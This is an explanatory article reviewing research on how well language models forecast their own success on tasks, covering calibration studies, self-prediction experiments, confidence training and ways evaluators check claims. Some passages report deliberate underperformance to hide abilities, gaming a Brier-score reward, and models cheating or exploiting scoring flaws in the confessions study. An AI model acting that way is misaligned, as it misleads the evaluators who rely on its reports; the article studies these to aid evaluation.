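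A prompt can improve calibration just by lowering all of a model's estimates. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and failed solutions. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points for working solutions and 12 points for failed ones, so searching for bugs barely helped it tell them apart. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points for working solutions and 18 for failed ones, and Claude by 8 and 16. A useful review should lower estimates more for failed solutions, as these did, but with so few tasks neither difference is statistically significant.

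For GPT, a simple statistical correction called *Platt scaling* produced better-calibrated estimates than the bug-finding prompt. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's stated probabilities into ones that match its past results. It reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. An error that small on 100 tasks suggests that the researchers fitted and scored the curve on the same tasks, so the error would probably be larger on new ones. The correction also cannot improve the order of the estimates. Because GPT's reviews barely separated good solutions from bad ones, the corrected estimates must mostly lie close to the overall success rate of 35%, which the customer could have found by counting successes.

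### Asking during the work

Forecasts made partway through a task could let a user stop an agent that is heading for failure. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave agents 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and allowed up to 70 tool calls (single commands or pieces of code that the agent runs) for each problem. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about the problem.

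This did not happen for most of the ten models and settings they tried. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated successes from failures, rose in the early steps and then fell below where it had started. It rose at first because they quickly became confident on tasks they would go on to solve, but their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at separating successes from failures as they worked. Models that wrote out hidden reasoning were no better at any of this than models that didn't.

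Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence instead fell as the work progressed. Their second agent estimated the chance of success when the work was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending ten points below the actual success rate. But the estimates fell about as much on tasks that the agent later completed as on those it failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on the successes. Using these estimates to decide which runs to stop would have stopped many that would otherwise have succeeded.

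The two studies used different models, benchmarks and questions. In the earlier study, agents judged their own unfinished work. In the later one, a separate agent read a record of another agent's work, and its prompt asked about signs of confusion. Such a prompt may make the reader more pessimistic as the record gets longer. Whatever the reason, a rise or fall in confidence during a task was poor evidence of how the task would end.

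### Ranking questions by difficulty

Researchers have also asked models to compare several tasks instead of judging one. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) note that a language model cannot run itself on a question to see what it would answer, so it has to estimate. They divided 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge and reasoning, into groups of four. They asked models to sort each group from easiest to hardest *for themselves*, then to answer the questions one at a time. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong, and otherwise if the model wrote more text before answering. The score is the share of pairs the model ordered correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

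The larger models scored around 70% and the smaller ones around 60%. GPT-4.1 got 73%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 68% and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 67%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable models without reasoning 68.7%, although the reasoning models were better at answering the questions.

The 70% score and the lower AUROC values on the coding tasks measure different things. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the groups, about 78% of pairs consisted of two questions they got right, and about 21% paired a success with a failure. For most pairs, then, the correct order depended on how long the answers were. A model could score well by predicting which questions would need the longest answers, even if it couldn't predict which ones it would get wrong.

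In another part of the benchmark, models predicted whether they would answer or refuse around 1,000 questions, some harmless and some about crime or other dangerous subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted its own behavior correctly only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For nearly all the models, well over half of the wrong predictions were that the model would refuse a question it then answered. This test measures willingness rather than ability, but it shows that models do not always overestimate what they will do.

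### Estimating overall ability

The broadest question to ask a model about its abilities is how capable it is overall. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) describes quick experiments from December 2026 in which he asked some of the newest models to estimate their own place on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number so that people can compare models over time.

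Recent models underestimate themselves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although the company sells them for very different jobs. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of the larger model, recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks and repeats Anthropic's advice to use Haiku 5.5 for large volumes of the simplest work, such as sorting messages into categories.

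The models also couldn't name their own size or version, only their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Ordinary chat products include this information in the developer's hidden instructions, which Variengien had left out. An evaluator who queries a model directly, rather than through a chat product, may therefore get a different account of its abilities than an ordinary user does.

He then gave the models web access and let them write and run code so that they could test themselves. Their estimates barely changed. When they did change, it was mostly because a model had worked out when its training data ended and concluded that it must have been released after that date. This inference is reasonable, but an outsider could make it from a release calendar, and it doesn't use anything the model found out about its own performance.

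Similarly, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts after failures on the contracts cost it money. An evaluator who lets a model test itself should therefore check the test results directly rather than rely on the model's summary of what they show about its ability.

### Too low overall and too high on each task

It may seem odd that models overestimate their chances on single tasks and underestimate their general ability. But a forecast for a task depends on two judgments, one about the model and one about the task. Ezra and colleagues use a standard formula from educational testing, the *Rasch model*, to compare models across benchmarks, and it also helps here. It gives the probability of success as

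$$\frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}},$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of whoever is taking the test and $\delta$ is the difficulty of the task. With an ability of 1 and a difficulty of 2, the chance of success is 27%. Now let the model underestimate its ability as 0, but also take the task for an easy one with a difficulty of −1. It will forecast 73%. It has underrated itself and is still badly overconfident, because it has misjudged the task by more than it has misjudged itself.

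Other differences between the studies could also explain the result. The coding forecasts came from models released between 2024 and early 2026, while Variengien's estimates came from models of late 2026. Newer models solve more tasks, so a model that still forecast a 75% chance of success on every task would be underconfident on a benchmark where it solved 90%. The measures also differ. A model can compare a coding task with other code it has seen, but to place itself on Epoch AI's index it needs information about how the scale works and what scores recent models have reached. Many of those scores may have been published after its training data ended. A low estimate may therefore reflect missing information about the index more than a misjudgment of the model's own abilities.

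Asking the same late-2026 model both questions would test these explanations. If Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a low score on the index and still forecast too many successes on hard programming tasks, changes between generations of models could not explain the difference.

### Asking which kinds of task a model can do

Someone deciding what to delegate usually wants to know which kinds of task the model can do, such as whether it can be trusted with database work but not with tax law. A forecast for one task is too narrow to answer this, and a single score for all tasks is too vague.

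In September 2026, the website The Stochastic Parrot asked 23 models who had made them, what they were best at and where they fell short, and had them rate themselves (*The Self-Assessment*, 2026). Five named the wrong company as their maker. The models that rated themselves highest for holding firm under pressure were not the ones that held firm in the site's own measurements. This is weak evidence because the site is run by machines, and holding firm is more a behaviour than an ability. But it agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' predictions of their own behaviour were almost uncorrelated with what they did.

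There is better evidence that how well models assess themselves depends on the subject. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, found that models' ability to judge their own confidence differed between factual and reasoning questions, and between multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, found that training a model to predict its own accuracy worked best on questions close to the training material. Accurate forecasts in one subject are therefore weak evidence that a model's forecasts in another will be accurate.

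These experiments still score answers to individual questions. To test the broader claim, a researcher would first ask a model for its expected success rate on each kind of task, or for a rule such as "I can fix errors that affect a single file". The researcher would then run the tasks and compare the results with the model's predictions for each kind. The coding studies did not do this, so they provide only indirect evidence about the broader claim.

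Researchers could learn more from their existing forecasts by grouping the tasks by kind. The figures below are invented and cover ten tasks of each kind.

| Kind of task | Forecast for every task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Web forms | 90% | 7 of 10 |
| Databases | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| Compilers | 70% | 1 of 10 |

This model is overconfident by 40 points on average, and within each kind of task its forecasts do not separate the tasks it will solve from the ones it will fail. Its AUROC over all 30 tasks is still 0.78, higher than any Kaddour and colleagues measured, because its forecasts correctly rank compiler tasks as harder than database tasks, and database tasks as harder than web forms. The forecasts can therefore help a user choose which kinds of work to give the model, but not which of two database jobs to check by hand.

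Conversely, a model may be good at identifying the harder tasks within each kind but fail to predict that it will do much worse on compilers than on web forms. An AUROC for a whole benchmark combines the two abilities, so a modest value such as 0.62 doesn't show whether the model can predict which kinds of task it can do.

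## What the forecasts rest on and how training changes them

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict which subjects they are good at. In one of their nine evaluations, they measured each model's success rate in each subject and compared it with several kinds of prediction. The figures are average correlations across the models tested.

| Prediction of a model's success rate in each subject | Correlation with the results |
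|---|---|
| Its own forecast, from a description | 0.06 |
| Its own forecast, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| Its forecast for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' forecasts for themselves, averaged, after seeing the questions | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual results, averaged | 0.83 |

Showing the model the questions helped a lot, but asking it about itself rather than about AI agents in general made almost no difference. The best prediction did not involve asking the model anything. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was specific to one model, because the models mostly did worse on the same subjects, so a forecast can be fairly accurate without self-knowledge.

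### Four possible sources

Suppose a model gives itself an 80% chance of writing a working query for a database system that came out last month. It might do so because the request is short, and short requests are usually easier than long ones. An experienced programmer or another model could make the same forecast for the same reason, and all of them would be wrong if the new system had an unusual syntax.

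The model may also be repeating claims about language models from its training text. That text describes earlier models, so forecasts based on it will tend to be too low for skills that newer models have gained. This may partly explain why recent models underrate themselves in Variengien's experiments. Nobody has yet written about how well models use last month's database system, so in that case the model could only rely on models' general reputation at programming.

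A third possibility is that the forecast reflects how consistent the model's answers are. If the model would write nearly the same query ten times out of ten, it may give a high forecast. This signal exists for any task, however new. But a model that always used the old syntax would also be consistent, so consistency doesn't show that the answers are correct.

Finally, the model might have information about itself that an outsider lacks, such as whether it has learned the new syntax. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behaviour. Only privileged access would give an evaluator a reason to ask the model itself rather than an otherwise equally well-informed outsider. It would be most useful on new tasks, which have no past results.

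Information that seems available only to the model may be available to others too. The *temperature* of a language model is a setting that controls how random its output is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Later work found that a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, because it was judging the sentence's style, as any reader could. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models also predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

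### Training a model to say whether it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to train this kind of forecast, described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave a language model a small extra output that estimates the probability that the model knows the answer to a question before it writes one. To get training data, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they put the question in the training set 20 times marked "I know" and 10 times marked "I don't know", so the best forecast for it was about 67%. They also considered having the model state its confidence in words, but early experiments showed no major gains.

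The table gives results for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on the first four kinds of question. Neither version's training included the mathematics problems.

| Questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
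| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The version trained only on trivia still predicted better than chance which questions of the other kinds it would get right. Its probabilities were often badly off, usually because they were too low. In arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well by how likely it was to get them right, so an evaluator could correct the probabilities after seeing some results. In story completion, it gave low probabilities for almost every question, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%.

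Training on more subjects improved the forecasts for the unseen mathematics problems, although the Brier scores for these problems look better than they should because the model got most of them wrong and gave them low forecasts. The model also went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so an evaluator couldn't have assumed that the forecasts for a new subject would err in the same direction as before.

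The forecasts also responded to information in the prompt. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model forecast an 18% chance that it could answer correctly. When they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the forecast rose to 78%, although the training for forecasts had included no such articles. This is useful, but anyone who could see the article would also have raised their estimate.

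To separate self-knowledge from general difficulty, the researchers compared two models with the same design but different training text, using only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average forecast was 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model B could answer. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on the others. Each model's forecasts contained some information specific to that model, but a difference of five to seven points is small when the outcomes are opposite.

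### Accuracy nearby, agreement further away

Yax and colleagues looked more closely at what models learn from this kind of training. They used ten small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

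They took a model's *accuracy* on a question to be the probability it gave to the correct option. Its *output consistency* measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$ and $M$ is the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a consistency of 0, and one that always picks the same option has a consistency of 1. Here are four possible cases in which option A is correct.

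| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The first and last models are equally consistent, but one is almost always right and the other is almost always wrong. A forecast that tracks consistency will be about the same for both.

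Before fine-tuning, the models stated in words how likely they were to answer correctly, and these estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. Yax and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) each model along with a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a single number. The training minimised the squared difference between this number and the original model's accuracy. On held-out topics from the same collections of questions, the correlation rose to 0.73. Part of the rise may come from using a probe instead of asking the model in words, because the probe and the fine-tuning were introduced together.

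The test topics were not used in training. For medicine, they were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. On these questions, the forecasts of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It gave high forecasts for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong answer. It also never forecast below 25%, the score for guessing among four options, although it scored lower than that on many questions.

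In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's forecasts followed accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84. The held-out topic, easy multiplication, was similar to the other kinds of multiplication and the easy addition and subtraction used in training. On science and medical questions, the forecasts of models trained on arithmetic again followed consistency.

The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely the forecasts tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy. During training, the models learned to follow consistency early, and only later learned how accurate they were on particular training questions and others close in meaning.

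The forecasts could have followed consistency only because the probe sat at the end of the network, where the model is about to output its answer probabilities. To check this, Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe in the middle. The forecasts' average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but they still followed consistency on science and medicine. Their close match with accuracy in arithmetic largely disappeared.

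When a model's forecast tracks how consistently it answers, Yax and colleagues compare this to first-person knowledge, because the model reads something about its own state. When the forecast tracks accuracy, they compare this to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model answer similar questions. If they are right, an evaluator can't learn from either how accurate the model will be on a new subject, which is what she most wants to know. The forecast would still track consistency there, but she could measure that herself, without knowing the correct answer, by asking the same question ten times. The forecast saves her those runs, but she can't learn from it whether an answer the model would give every time is true.

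They suggest that such confident errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiments cover only small models and factual questions answered without reasoning. Unlike a model answering from memory, a coding agent may discover a confident mistake by running its program, but by then the agent is no longer making a forecast.

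### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether models have any private knowledge of themselves. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, so that both had the same evidence. If the first model predicts its own behaviour on new tasks better than the second does, it may be using something that the examples do not contain.

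The questions were simple, such as what the second character of a model's response to a prompt would be, or whether it would continue a series with an odd or even number. The model couldn't write out any reasoning first. Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples did not close the gap.

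Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models could not beat a simple guess when predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. It also limits how useful self-prediction is for assessing capabilities. Binder and colleagues point out that predicting one word saves almost no time, because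 an evaluator can just run the model. Predicting the result of an hour-long programming job would save much more, but a model is unlikely to be able to simulate that much work before it answers.

Llama also had no advantage in predicting its own behavior on a question closer to reliability, namely whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to make the same prediction about Llama, was correct 76.5% of the time.

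Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model's success at predicting itself may only reflect similarity. Two models with similar training tend to give similar answers and make similar predictions, and every model is most similar to itself. A fair comparison therefore has to set a model's predictions about itself against those of a nearly identical model.

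They studied 21 open models, including versions of a model called OLMo that differed only in their random starting point. They took pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability. This shows the preference the model uses when writing. They also asked each model which sentence was better, and checked whether its answers matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched the probabilities of similar models.

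The more similar two models were, the better one's judgments matched the other's probabilities, but a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. The correlation between a model's judgments and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next in a text, gave the same result. The models judged grammar well, so a failure to understand the questions doesn't explain these results.

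The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage only after training, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training and acknowledge that other settings or larger models might give a different result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require them to be aware of how they process information. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator needs to know whether another forecaster would do as well, and Song and colleagues' evidence suggests that a nearly identical model would.

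Later results are also mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Training improved the predictions, but a model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as one trained on its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by different models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from hidden reasoning that only the model could see, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, also showed the advantage.

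*Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), is the study most directly relevant to ability. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's activity on the same question. On full test sets, the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe that had learned when one model succeeds would usually be right about the other.

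The researchers then tested the probes only on questions where the two models differed. A model's own activity now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions for every pair of models, but still gave none on mathematics. They suggest that facts differ from mathematics because whether a model can retrieve a particular fact depends on what that model has stored. So there does seem to be some private information about success, but it is modest and limited to certain subjects. A probe can also read information that the model would not put into words, so a spoken forecast could leave out even this.

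### Predicting success from the outside

An evaluator can have a second system predict whether the first will succeed. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. Using a stronger predictor mattered more than having a model predict its own results.

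A predictor of this kind may still be hard to understand. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), language models rate the demands of each task on a set of general scales, and a separate program, called an *assessor*, uses the ratings to predict how a given model will perform. In its simplest form, the assessor resembles the Rasch model from the previous section, but with several kinds of difficulty instead of one.

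For example, an evaluator might rate a thousand programming tasks from 0 to 5 for specialised knowledge and for the number of steps involved. If the model nearly always succeeds on tasks rated 3 or lower on both scales and rarely succeeds on the rest, she has a rough success condition. She can then rate a new task and predict whether the model will succeed, without running the model or asking it to predict its own success.

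This still requires behavioural tests, because the assessor has to be trained on past results. It also needs new results when the model changes, and it will miss anything the scales leave out. Self-forecasts avoid the need for these tests only if she takes them at face value. To correct them for overconfidence, she needs past results, which she could also use to train an assessor. The sensible way to test a self-forecast is therefore to check whether adding it to an outside prediction makes that prediction more accurate.

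### Rewarding the true probability

If a model has useful information about its chances of success, training can reward it for reporting that information. Training with the Brier score does this because the expected score is lowest when the stated chance $c$ equals the true chance $p$. The loss is $(1-c)^2$ when the model succeeds and $c^2$ when it fails, so the average loss is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which simplifies to $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. If the true chance is 0.3, the average loss is 0.21 when the model says 0.3 and 0.57 when it says 0.9.

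Squaring the error is important because training on the unsquared error would push the model towards certainty. If the loss were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, its expected value would be $p(1-c)+(1-p)c$. With a true chance of $p=0.3$, the expected loss would be 0.42 for a forecast of $c=0.3$ but only 0.30 for a forecast of $c=0$.

The Brier score also can't be the whole reward for a model that chooses its own answers. Such a model could get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the Brier loss from a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected reward is

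$$p - \left[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. Training reasoning models this way greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of question not used in training. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse. However, the models stated their confidence after reasoning and answering, so the results show more about judging finished work than about deciding in advance which work to hand over.

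No reward can make a model's forecasts separate its right answers from its wrong ones if nothing inside the model distinguishes them. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions the same way every time, 80 of its answers are right, and nothing inside it distinguishes those from the other 20. Its best forecast is an 80% chance of being right on every question. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't show which 20 answers are wrong. Yax and colleagues trained their models with a squared loss of the same kind and found roughly this pattern on unfamiliar subjects.

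Training a model to forecast its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its behaviour could improve its predictions, but the behaviour changed too, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before training. The gains did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. In the experiments of Yax and colleagues, the trained version could no longer answer the questions at all, so it could only be used to forecast the original model's performance. An evaluator who trains a model to forecast better should retest the trained version on both the forecasts and the tasks.

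### Training models to confess

OpenAI researchers have tried rewarding a different kind of self-report. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), they trained GPT-5 Thinking to report, when asked after its answer, whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task loses no reward by admitting it.

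The researchers tested the model in situations unlike those used in training, including ones that gave it an incentive to invent facts or exploit a flaw in how its work was scored. When it misbehaved, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The method depends on the assumption that it is easier to confess honestly than to invent a cover story that would fool the system judging the confession. The researchers found some support for this assumption, especially for serious misbehaviour.

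A confession can help someone choose which finished work to inspect, but it comes too late to help her decide whether to assign the task. It is most useful when the model knows it took a shortcut, such as skipping a test it was told to run, and it won't reveal a wrong answer that the model believes is right.

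## Checking the answers with few tests

An evaluator who doubts a system's answer can check it by running the system. How many runs she needs depends largely on the form of the claim. If a delivery robot claims that it can bring cold yoghurt across town this afternoon, one trip is enough to check this. If it claims that it can do so every afternoon of the year, a single trip can disprove the claim if the yoghurt arrives warm, but can't prove it.

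A *witness* is a case that proves a "there is" claim, and a *counterexample* is a case that refutes an "always" claim. The table shows whether a single run can prove or refute each of four claims about a list of deliveries.

| Claim | If the run succeeds | If the run fails |
|---|---|---|
| "I can handle this delivery" | proved | in doubt |
| "I can handle at least one of these, for example number 7" | proved | only the example is in doubt |
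| "I can handle all of these" | slightly more likely | refuted |
| "I can handle none of these" | refuted | slightly more likely |

If results vary between runs, the evaluator needs more than one run to check a claim. Suppose the robot claims a 90% chance of success on a trip. She could send it ten times and accept the claim if it succeeds at least eight times. A robot with a true 90% chance passes this test 93% of the time, and one with a 40% chance passes it about 1% of the time. Small exaggerations are harder to detect. She needs about 70 runs to tell 90% from 80% with a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim and a 20% risk of accepting the exaggerated one.

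It also matters who chooses the tests. The robot may choose the witness for a "there is" claim, since a single success proves it. For a claim about all deliveries, the evaluator has to choose, because a robot that picks its own tests can pass them all and fail every other delivery. If she picks at random, the 3/n bound applies. If she only wants a counterexample, she can run the hardest deliveries first.

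A success condition combines two claims. When a delivery robot says "I deliver chilled food cold on exactly those trips that take under twenty minutes", it claims that every shorter trip succeeds and every other trip fails. If the evaluator knows that only trip length matters and that a longer trip is never easier, she needs only two tests, both near the limit. A success at nineteen minutes shows that the robot can handle shorter trips too, and a failure at twenty-one shows that it would also fail on longer ones. Without that knowledge, she has to sample on both sides of the limit. The failure at twenty-one minutes is still weaker evidence than the success at nineteen, because the robot might have managed the longer trip with a better bag.

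### Why a denial is hard to check

"I can't do this task" is a claim about every way of attempting the task. A failed run shows only that the system did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time it had. To confirm the denial, an evaluator has to consider whether the system would have succeeded with a clearer request, a program it lacked or another attempt. For example, a system that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 90% chance of failing ten times in a row. But a user who can recognise a success and is willing to try 299 times has a 95% chance of getting one.

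*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often failures have such causes. Its benchmark has 100 problems in which an agent has to find an answer and then prove it to a checking program. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 over three runs. The researchers examined its results on 40 of the problems, where it failed 16 times. In 7 of those failures it made mistakes with its tools or with the rules for communicating with the checker, and in 8 it identified the right method but still did not pass. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, failed 31 times, and 18 of those failures involved mistakes with tools or communication rules.

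Shu and colleagues also admitted a problem to the benchmark only after a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had finished it within the time limit with a reference solution and a hint about the problem's hidden structure. A list of Sol's unaided failures would therefore be a poor guide to what it could do with help. Following a solution is easier than finding one, though, so Sol may not have been able to solve all 100 problems alone.

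Whether the reason for a failure matters depends on who is asking. A customer whose yoghurt arrives warm has learned what she needs to know about her own orders, whatever the reason. An evaluator deciding whether a system could do something dangerous when other people use it needs to know why it failed, because those people may give it better tools and ask in other ways.

### Understatement and the forecasting record

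A system that overstates its ability will fail at tasks it predicted it could do, so its forecasts will score badly. A system that understates its ability can still score well if it also fails at the tasks it predicted it couldn't do. Suppose a language model can translate ten French documents and ten Basque ones. It forecasts a 100% chance of success for each French document and 0% for each Basque one, then translates the French documents well and produces nonsense for the Basque ones. Its Brier score is 0, its overconfidence is 0 and its AUROC is 1. These are the best possible scores, even though the model reported only half of what it can do.

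The scores cannot reveal the problem because they compare forecasts with results, and the model influences both. Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately perform below their ability.

A model can also understate its abilities by mistake. For example, it may have learned from old text that language models cannot read Basque. If it tries anyway, some of its translations will be good, and its low forecasts will count against it. The error stays hidden if the model declines the task or gives up early because it expects to fail, or if the evaluator tests only the tasks the model accepts. Evaluators can easily make that mistake when they are asking the model in order to run fewer tests.

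She can guard against this by telling the model to attempt a random sample of the tasks it said it could not do. If the model can do at least 10% of those tasks, 29 such tests have a 95% chance of including at least one success. This works well against sincere errors, but a model that fails on purpose will fail these tests too.

The record of denials and failures may look the same whether the model sincerely misjudged an ability or deliberately withheld it, but the difference affects how far the evaluator should trust its other answers. A sincere error is likely to affect answers about related subjects, such as other languages with little text online. If the model withheld the ability deliberately, every other denial that served the same purpose is in doubt.

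### Drawing out an ability the system denied

The usual response to this difficulty is *elicitation*, which means trying to get a system's best performance before concluding that it cannot do something. An evaluator can reword the request, show the model worked examples, supply tools, allow more time or take the best of several attempts. The agents studied by Shu and colleagues performed much better with suitable guidance, ranging from practical instructions to knowledge about the problem, and the researchers found tools essential for the practical proof tasks.

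Fine-tuning is a stronger check because it changes the model instead of asking it to cooperate. Suppose the evaluator trains the model that denied knowing Basque on fifty correct translations, and it then translates new documents well. If those documents contain hundreds of words and many grammatical forms absent from the examples, the training cannot have taught them. The model must already have known them, so its denial was false. This holds whether the model was mistaken or uncooperative.

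The argument gets weaker as the training gets longer. With fifty thousand translations, the model might simply have learned Basque. The evaluator can check this by giving the same training to a similar model that she has good reason to think never knew the language. If that model improves as much, the training probably taught the skill. (If she wants to know what someone could make the model do with a week of training, the distinction no longer matters, since the answer is the same either way.)

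Fine-tuning also requires correct examples, or at least an automatic way to recognise a correct result. Evaluators may have neither for the tasks they most want to know about, such as research that no human has yet done. If the trained model still fails, that doesn't prove it can't do the task. The evaluator should become more confident in the model's denial as she tries stronger methods, but a success with any of them would settle the question.

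### How many tests forecasts can save

Most users don't need an exact list of what a system can and cannot do. If an average success rate is enough, an evaluator can combine forecasts for a large pool of tasks with test results from a random sample of them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many predictions that are easy to produce.

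Suppose an agent forecasts its chance of solving each of 10,000 programming tasks, and the forecasts average 70%. An evaluator runs 100 of the tasks, chosen at random. The forecasts for those 100 averaged 72%, but the agent solved 36. The forecasts were 36 points too high on average, and subtracting that from 70% gives an estimate of 34% for the whole pool. From the tests alone, she would have estimated 36%. The adjusted estimate is lower because the tasks in her sample had slightly higher forecasts than the rest, which suggests that the sample was a little too easy.

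Bad forecasts do not bias this estimate, because the random tests measure the average error and the method subtracts it. An agent that adds thirty points to every forecast changes nothing. But if its forecasts have little to do with its results, the adjustment only adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the adjustment a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{pool}} - \bar f_{\text{tested}}\right),$$

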